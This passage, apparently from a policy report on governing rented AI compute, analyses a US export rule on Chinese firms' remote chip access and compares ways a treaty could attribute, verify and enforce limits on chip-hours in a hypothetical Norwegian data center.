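|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer's subsidiary | Singapore | China | 1,000 | Yes |
| Carmaker's subsidiary | Singapore | Germany | 1,000 | No |
| Carmaker's subsidiary | China | Germany | 1,000 | Yes |
| AI developer | China | China | 700 | No, below the threshold |
| Online shop's recommendation system | China | China | 1,000 | No, exempt use |

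The rule applies if either the company renting the chips or its parent is headquartered in China. It therefore covers the AI developer even if it rents through Singapore, and the German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary even though its parent is German.

In civil aviation, the State of the Operator also depends on the user's seat of business, but not on where the user's owners are based. If a Spanish group owned an airline with its principal place of business in Chile, Chile would still be the State of the Operator. That works for aviation because Chile can inspect the airline's offices, crews and maintenance. A company renting chips may be only a shell, so its parent's seat is often better evidence of who benefits from the computing.

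The parent company can be hard to find, however. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that in November the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware to China. A data-center operator that sees only a customer's contract and company papers can investigate much less than a government can.

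A Chinese AI developer with no parent company might also fall outside the definition if it moved its headquarters to Singapore, even if its engineers stayed in Shanghai. But the bureau tells companies to check for ownership or control by persons in the listed countries, which should reveal some of these cases.

The rule uses the parent company's state only to identify customers. China does not have to report its companies' rentals, supervise them or answer for what they do. The exporter or operator investigates the customer, and the United States decides whether to grant the license.

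### What the rule exempts

The license requirement for data centers does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because the bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. But a tenant could later use the same chips to train a language model, so the operator needs some way to check what the tenant runs to know whether the exemption still applies. It would not need this check if the exemption depended only on who the tenant is.

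A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up where they are not allowed. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

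An American cloud company could therefore bring chips to Johor without the country license. It would still need a license under section 744.24 if it knew the chips would provide more than the threshold to a Chinese company. Access to chips at the same site is thus easier for some companies and harder for others, depending on where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

Both parts of the rule apply to chips that go abroad. Its stated purpose is to control computing power in foreign data centers, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

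### Chips already abroad

An operator that buys chips for permitted customers may need a license to rent them to others later, because US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose the Johor company buys 1,000 H100s in 2027 to serve Malaysian banks, then two years later rents them to the Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary instead. This counts as a transfer even though the chips stay in their racks.

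The chips are covered even if the company holding them took no part in the original export, and they remain covered after someone builds them into a foreign-made server. US export controls often do not apply to foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on that allowance here.

Like a nuclear obligation, the rule follows the item and gives the supplier state a right of consent. But Australia attaches its obligations under a treaty when it ships the uranium, while the United States is also applying its condition to chips that companies installed before the rule existed.

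Data centers that were already providing listed customers with more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional grace period of 30 days.

The threat of export restrictions works against an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but less well against one that has all the chips it needs or can get other chips elsewhere. Port state control is similarly limited against ships that avoid strict ports.

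Morrison Foerster objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies. Operators have a reasonable complaint if they relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 advice that such services were outside export controls. The government could answer that the chips remained subject to those controls, whatever the status of the service. That is a stronger argument for requiring licenses for future rentals than for treating past ones as unlawful.

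### The case for the rule and the cost to industry

The bureau argues that rented computing power can do the same harm as chips that a company owns. It could help a foreign state develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere to companies whose ultimate parent was in China, and the bureau calls the new rule a logical extension of that requirement. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule's aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

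The amount of rented computing supports that argument. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. If that is roughly right, controls that ignored rental would miss a large part of the computing they were meant to restrict.

Renting differs from owning, though, because an operator can cut off a tenant within minutes, while a buyer in China keeps its chips. The operator can also keep records of the rental and report suspicious use. These differences are a reason to allow more rentals than sales, as the threshold and the case-by-case review might do. How much the differences matter will depend on how many licenses the bureau grants.

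Soon after the rule appeared, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of that business may return once operators get licenses or find other customers. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the rule, which makes large clusters harder to rent than many small ones.

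The way the government made the rule also drew criticism. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule written by others. Companies can point out problems during the comment period, but the license requirement took effect before they could do so.

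### Malaysia's missing list

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On November 18 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators there should comply with the US rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they apply to data centers that serve third parties. The government planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

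The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on December 1 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept a US condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept a condition that kept Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and producing chips for their own markets. Anwar was discussing chip production rather than rental, but a host country that wants both American and Chinese investment has the same reason to resist a rule that sorts data center customers by where their parent companies are based.

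Malaysia has powers within its borders that the United States lacks. It ordered operators across the 117 projects not to host the seven blacklisted companies, lease them capacity or do business with them. But Johari told parliament the same day that his officials could not enforce the American rules properly because they did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked Washington for a list.

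Australia gives Euratom that kind of information with every shipment of uranium, because their agreement requires it. The US rule creates no such arrangement with Malaysia, yet under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter export controls. Malaysia could therefore be penalized for failing to stop customers it had no reliable way to identify.

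## One rented cluster counted under each model

Suppose a data center in Norway holds 10,000 H100s that came from the United States under American export rules. A Japanese leasing company owns the chips, and a French company runs the site and sells access. Over 30 days the site can supply 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 30).

Company A, from Brazil, reserves 6,000 chips for the month, and Company B, from India, reserves 3,000. The French company sells the other 1,000 by the hour to customers in many countries. Company A needs only 4,000 chips in the second half of the month, so it sublets 2,000 to Company C, from Kenya, for the last 15 days.

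| User | Days 1–15 (million chip-hours) | Days 16–30 (million chip-hours) | Month (million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Brazil) | 2.16 | 1.44 | 3.60 |
| C (Kenya) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B (India) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| Hourly customers | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.60 | 7.20 |

The sublease alone can cause chips to be counted twice. If Brazil declared everything that A reserved, 4.32 million chip-hours, and Kenya declared what C used, the total for all customers would be 7.92 million, more than the site can supply. If each state declared the most chips its company held at any time in the month, the register would total 12,000 chips instead of 10,000. Monthly averages avoid this problem, giving 5,000 chips for A, 1,000 for C, 3,000 for B and 1,000 for the hourly customers.

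The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. They estimate that 16 H100s would need two years for a run of that size, or about 280,000 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, A's 3.6 million chip-hours would be enough for almost 13 such runs, and the whole cluster could finish one in 28 hours.

### Five rules for the same machines

Drafters could attribute this cluster to the state where it is located, the state where the owner registers the chips, or the state of the operator. They could also use nuclear obligation accounting. Its original form would record the conditions that supplier states place on the chips, while an adapted form would record the state of the tenant using each chip-hour. The table treats the French company as the operator and assumes that the Japanese owner registers its chips in Japan.

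| Rule | Who reports | Whose limit the chip-hours count against | Who supervises | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Norway | Norway, 7.2 million | Norway | Norway |
| Registry of the chips | Japan | Japan, 7.2 million | Japan, if Norway admits its inspectors | Japan |
| Operator's state | France | France, 7.2 million | France, if Norway admits its inspectors | France |
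| Supplier ledger | Norway, to the United States | Nobody's | Norway, with American consent for some uses | Norway, to the United States |
| Tenant ledger | Norway, from the French company's records | Brazil 3.6 million, India 2.16 million, Kenya 0.72 million, other states 0.72 million | Norway at the site, tenants' states through their companies | Each tenant's state for its own companies |

Some authors have proposed parts of these rules for compute. The territorial rule appears in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which describes a hypothetical treaty that would make states responsible for the features of advanced AI chips in their territory, including a unique identifier. States would also tell an international organization where such chips are. A similar register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would list the chips' location, type, number, serial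 numbers and connections, but it has no entry for tenants.

Richardson and colleagues come closest to the operator rule. They suggest that a government could use companies headquartered at home to keep records, verify AI developers' commitments and enforce regulations in data centers abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) comes closer to a tenant rule. To ease privacy concerns among close allies, it suggests that the United States could let compute providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is domiciled. That proposal covers reporting, but not limits or responsibility.

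Nobody appears to have proposed a version of Article 83 bis or of nuclear obligations for rented chips, so the results for those models are inferences from how the older regimes work. The last row of the table shows only one possible design, and a strict copy of nuclear practice would instead make Norway answer for breaches, as the state that holds the material.

The choice of rule matters most for counting. Under the territorial rule, every foreign tenant would use up part of Norway's limit, so Norway would have a reason to turn tenants away or charge them for the part they use.

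The registry rule puts all 7.2 million chip-hours on Japan's account, although the Japanese company only collects rent. But the rule has a practical advantage, because outsiders can identify owners more easily than sites. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the facilities of only 15%. A fuller search would locate more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

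The supplier ledger would not change when A sublets to C, unless the American conditions required consent for a new user. Norway could use the ledger to see whose permission it needs, but not how much computing Brazil is using.

### Keeping a ledger of tenants

A tenant ledger needs a list of chips by serial number, which changes only when someone installs or removes hardware, and a monthly account of who used them. The French company already has to meter its customers' use to bill them. Norway could pass on the totals, and Brazil, India and Kenya could confirm their entries against their own companies' invoices, much as both governments involved approve an entry in ICAO's register.

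The sublease would be easy to miss. The French company may not know that C exists, because its contract is with A. Unless A reports the sublease, the 0.72 million chip-hours stay on Brazil's account. A would want to report it if Brazil were close to its limit, and might even set up C as a shell company in Kenya to move the hours to Kenya's account. The ledger would therefore also need to record each tenant's ultimate parent, and the agreement would have to specify whether the hours count against the tenant's state or the parent's.

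The hourly customers are numerous but small. If 1,000 of them shared the pool equally, each would use 720 chip-hours, about a quarter of one percent of what a run at the treaty limit needs. A developer would have to open about 390 such accounts to reach the limit. The French company could use only simple identity checks for small customers if it also looked for groups of accounts being used together.

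The ledger needs a separate entry for unsold hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips did, lets others verify the record, and shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. If customers bought only 60% of the hourly pool, 288,000 chip-hours would be left over, slightly more than a run at the limit requires. The ledger could count those hours against the French company unless power readings showed that the chips were idle.

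Companies may object that such a ledger exposes their business. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both owners and users of large-scale compute make declarations, and treats declarations of use as more sensitive because they would cover model weights, data and code. Monthly totals reveal much less. Still, a competitor who saw A's total jump could guess that A had begun a large training run, so governments would probably keep the entries confidential.

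### Which company is the operator?

Under aviation rules, oversight can move to the state of the company that operates the aircraft. In a data center, two companies share the operator's role. The French company's staff keep the chips powered, cooled and connected, like the crew that comes with a wet lease. Company A decides what the chips do and bears the commercial risk, which makes it more like an airline with a dry lease. A time charter of a ship matches this arrangement more closely than either kind of aircraft lease.

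If the French company is the operator, France counts all 7.2 million chip-hours and nobody has to identify the tenants. If the tenants are the operators, the count matches the tenant ledger. An agreement that copied the phrase "State of the Operator" from aviation without defining it would leave France and Brazil to argue over which of them counts 3.6 million chip-hours.

The type of rental also affects the comparison. A tenant that rents bare servers and installs its own software controls most of what happens on them. It controls less if it instead sends data to a platform managed by the cloud company, which can then usually see more of the work.

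If the agreement defines the operator as the company that sells access to the chips, the sublease would make A the operator of C's 2,000 chips on day 16, although A has no staff in Norway and cannot enter the building. A definition based on control of the machines would leave France responsible for those chips all month.

In a long dry lease, one state can hold most of the powers it needs to supervise the operator. In cloud rental, those powers remain divided between states. France can order its company to cut off C, while Brazil can question A's managers and read A's code. An agreement that names only one state as the state of the operator will therefore give that state some duties it cannot perform well.

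### What changes when the asset is a chip

Aircraft and ships need a nationality partly because they spend time outside every state's territory. The Norwegian chips may stay in the same racks for years, and Norway has authority over the building the whole time. A registry is therefore less necessary for a data center than for a ship.

The one explicit proposal for a flag state for computing concerns data centers in orbit, which do move. In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, proposes that data on a satellite licensed in the United States remain under American law wherever the satellite flies. Other countries' data laws would apply only at ground stations. To qualify for this protection, operators would have to prove cryptographically that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

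Space law already supports part of the idea. According to the International Bar Association's *In orbit*, jurisdiction over a data center in space begins with the state that registers it. But a satellite has no host state that can send in an inspector or switch off the electricity. Yaffe is also concerned with privacy law and export controls, and does not propose counting compute. His proposal gives little reason to assign a building in Norway to a foreign flag state.

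Rentals also change much faster than aircraft leases. A's sublease lasts 15 days, which ICAO's task force would have considered too short to justify an Article 83 bis transfer. The hourly pool could involve up to 720,000 one-hour rentals in the month. Governments could not approve these one by one, so they would have to agree on standing rules and compare totals afterward, as Australia does when it consents in advance to a whole reprocessing program.

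The comparison with uranium is weakest once the computing is over. Uranium remains after each stage of processing, so an inspector can weigh it and check the weight against the records. Chip-hours are gone once tenants use them. On day 31 an inspector can count the 10,000 chips but cannot measure what A did with them on day 3, and has to rely on evidence from that time, such as logs, power readings and saved copies of a model in training. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work in a data center that all sides trust, to check that it produces the declared result.

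A trained model persists, as does the plutonium that forms in a reactor and takes on the fuel's obligations, and a treaty could attach similar conditions to a model trained in Norway. However, the developer can copy the model at almost no cost and send it abroad in minutes. An account could record which states had conditions on the model, but dividing the model among them by weight or by chip-hours would mean little once there were many copies. Similarly, a supplier that demanded its chips back after a breach could not recover the computing they had already done.

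Norway can cut the electricity, a power with no counterpart at sea or in nuclear supply. *How to Catch a GPU* treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since someone can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. But if C broke the rules on day 20, shutting down the building would also stop the 8,000 chips that C was not using. The French company could end C's access and leave the other chips running, so Norway would do better to order that first and cut the power only if the company refuses.

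### When a swap would mislead

Suppose the agreement attaches conditions to particular clusters and lets companies swap those conditions between clusters, as Euratom does with uranium. One condition requires inspectors to check any training on B's 3,000 chips in Norway. B also rents 3,000 H100s in Canada without that condition. Each group supplies 2.16 million chip-hours a month, and B asks to move the condition to the Canadian chips.

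In Norway, a fast network connects all of B's chips. In Canada, the chips are in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart propose this layout to let chips generate text efficiently while keeping them out of large training runs. After the swap, inspectors would check for training in Canada, where the chips are poorly suited to it, and B could train in Norway without inspection. The chip-hours balance, but the swap has made the condition ineffective. For much the same reason, nuclear operators are not allowed to move a supplier's conditions from enriched to depleted uranium.

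If the agreement limited only each state's total chip-hours, the same swap would do no harm, because India's total would not change. Swaps become misleading when a condition depends on what a cluster can do, who can inspect it or when the work takes place.

A test of equivalence for compute would therefore have to cover more than chip-hours. It could convert different chips into H100-equivalents by speed, as Scher and colleagues do, though they acknowledge that memory matters too. It would also have to compare the networks and the inspectors' rights of entry. It should apply only to future hours, because otherwise A could finish a training run in June and in July move the conditions on that run to chips that had been idle.

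Even a sound comparison may become outdated as training methods change. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. Governments would have to keep reviewing which clusters count as equivalent.

### Who is to blame for a forbidden run

Suppose C trains a model at the treaty limit on its 2,000 chips, which takes 140 hours, or just under six days. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party must prevent "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limit and must report large permitted runs before they begin. The company that runs the site may also have to declare what its chips are doing.

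Norway has jurisdiction over the site, France over the operator, Kenya over C, and Brazil over A, which passed the chips on. The article on training does not say which government should act first. All four governments could share the blame, but each could also have expected another to report the run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using the duty to report to distinguish guilty parties from innocent ones. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation sooner than an international inspector can. A report from the French company would suggest that C is responsible, while silence would suggest that the company was complicit. The same reasoning could apply to Norway if the company told the Norwegian government and that government did not tell the other parties.

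This test gives operators a good reason to watch their tenants, but an operator may stay silent for innocent reasons. If it protects its customers' secrets, it may see only power use and network traffic, which C could try to disguise. A complicit operator could also protect itself by reporting the run only after it was over. A deadline for reporting specific warning signs would reduce both problems. It would also be easier to prove that Norway missed a deadline than that it had secretly supported C.

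The operator must also know who its users are. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on chip use, and only two include identity checks by compute providers on their customers. In this cluster, an operator without such checks might report A for something C had done.

For ambiguous evidence, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends gradual steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the cluster. That is sensible when a mistake could interrupt the work of thousands of customers. But if C's run takes six days and the deadline for clarification is two weeks, the run will end before a reply is due. The parties could let inspectors pause a single tenant's chips early, when a mistake would still do little harm, and require more evidence before anyone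 shuts down the site.

### A lenient registry

Suppose the registry rule applies and the Japanese owner re-registers its chips in a small state that charges low fees and makes few checks. The hardware stays where it is, and A, B and C notice no change. But the small state now has to report on the cluster, supervise it and take responsibility for it, probably without any inspectors who are familiar with H100s.

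Norway could limit the damage by acting as a port state does. It would be in a stronger position than most ports because the chips stay in place, while a ship leaves after a few days. The main danger would be an agreement that made Norway defer to the register, as Luxembourg defers to Estonia over Estonia's data embassy.

A published ranking of registers would work less well for data centers than for ships. The Paris authorities need many inspections to tell a poor flag from an unlucky one, and a small register might cover only two or three data centers. Inspectors would have to judge each site on its own record.

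Limits would make the problem worse. If the small state were allowed up to 10,000 chips and had no AI industry, it could sell its entire allowance to foreign owners. Shipping registries sell nationality without any share of a global limit. States could ban such sales or allow them openly, as in a market for emission permits. If they did neither, the allowance would go to whichever owner paid the registration fee.

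The tenant ledger would not remove this incentive. A could rent through a subsidiary in the small state, and its chip-hours would then move off Brazil's account unless the ledger counted them against the state of the ultimate parent company.

### A host that seizes the site

Suppose the host government takes over the building at the start of day 11. The tenants have used 2.4 million chip-hours, and the site can supply another 4.8 million by the end of the month, enough for 17 training runs at the treaty limit.

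The territorial rule still gives a clear answer, because the host counts the chips and is responsible for them. It is also the worst rule for finding out what happens next, since the state that reports on the cluster is the one that seized it. Under the registry rule, Japan would be in Bermuda's position, with duties toward machines it could not inspect. Under the operator rule, France would have records up to day 10 and staff who could no longer enter the building.

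A tenant ledger would need a rule that moves everything to the host state's account from the moment of seizure. If it kept charging the original reservations, A and C would together add 2.88 million chip-hours to their states' accounts for days 11 to 30 without being able to use any of them. Responsibility would be easier to settle than in C's case, because the seizure would be the host state's own act.

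Recovering control is harder. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* considers the risk of losing it in the American chip deals of 2025. According to the reports it cites, the United Arab Emirates could buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. If relations soured, the United States could limit export licenses, while the Gulf states might freeze payments or even "try to seize control of the chips". According to the article, American officials would have more reason to fear that a single national project would absorb all the chips if G42 owned the entire cluster and American companies only rented their parts.

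Ownership by a foreign company would make a seizure harder to present as an ordinary business dispute, but it would not physically stop one, as the aircraft lessors found in Russia. A host can also take control gradually. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a government may change its tax, energy or security rules once a data center "can no longer be moved".

Remote shutdown could give outsiders a power that Bermuda lacked. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for mechanisms on the chips that would let its governing council disable them if it could not verify compliance. In 2025 they thought that mechanisms secure enough for remote monitoring would take another two to five years to develop. Host states would have reason to worry about remote shutdown, because whoever controlled it could also stop their hospitals and banks from using the chips. These states would probably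 insist that several governments approve any shutdown.

### A host outside the agreement

If the same cluster stood in a country that had not joined, a purely territorial register would omit all 7.2 million chip-hours, even if Japan, France, Brazil, India and Kenya were all parties. The other rules would recover some of the information because each of those states could question its own companies, but none could inspect the site unless the host country agreed.

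*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that such a host could misuse the chips itself or rent them to a party to the agreement. It suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states, and diplomacy and pressure to persuade other states to join. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that parties normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement. These measures would do more about future shipments than about 10,000 chips already installed.

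The reverse case is easier to manage. If C's home state were outside the agreement but the cluster were in Norway, inspectors could still check C's work. Scher and colleagues would rely on that monitoring, and mention a ban on remote access for non-parties only as a further option. No other proposal compared in *How to Catch a GPU* includes restrictions on such access.

A host can also accept inspections without joining. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. They propose a similar arrangement for AI, mainly because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Such an arrangement could also suit other hosts that want foreign tenants but have political reasons not to sign.

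If a host refuses even that, outside monitoring may find the building without revealing its customers. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the reliable limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so this cluster would be near the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Parties could also forbid their companies to rent at sites that refuse inspectors. A, B and C would then have to leave, and the French company would have to choose between its other customers and the host's policy. The rule would fail if the host could fill the empty racks with customers from home or from other countries outside the agreement.
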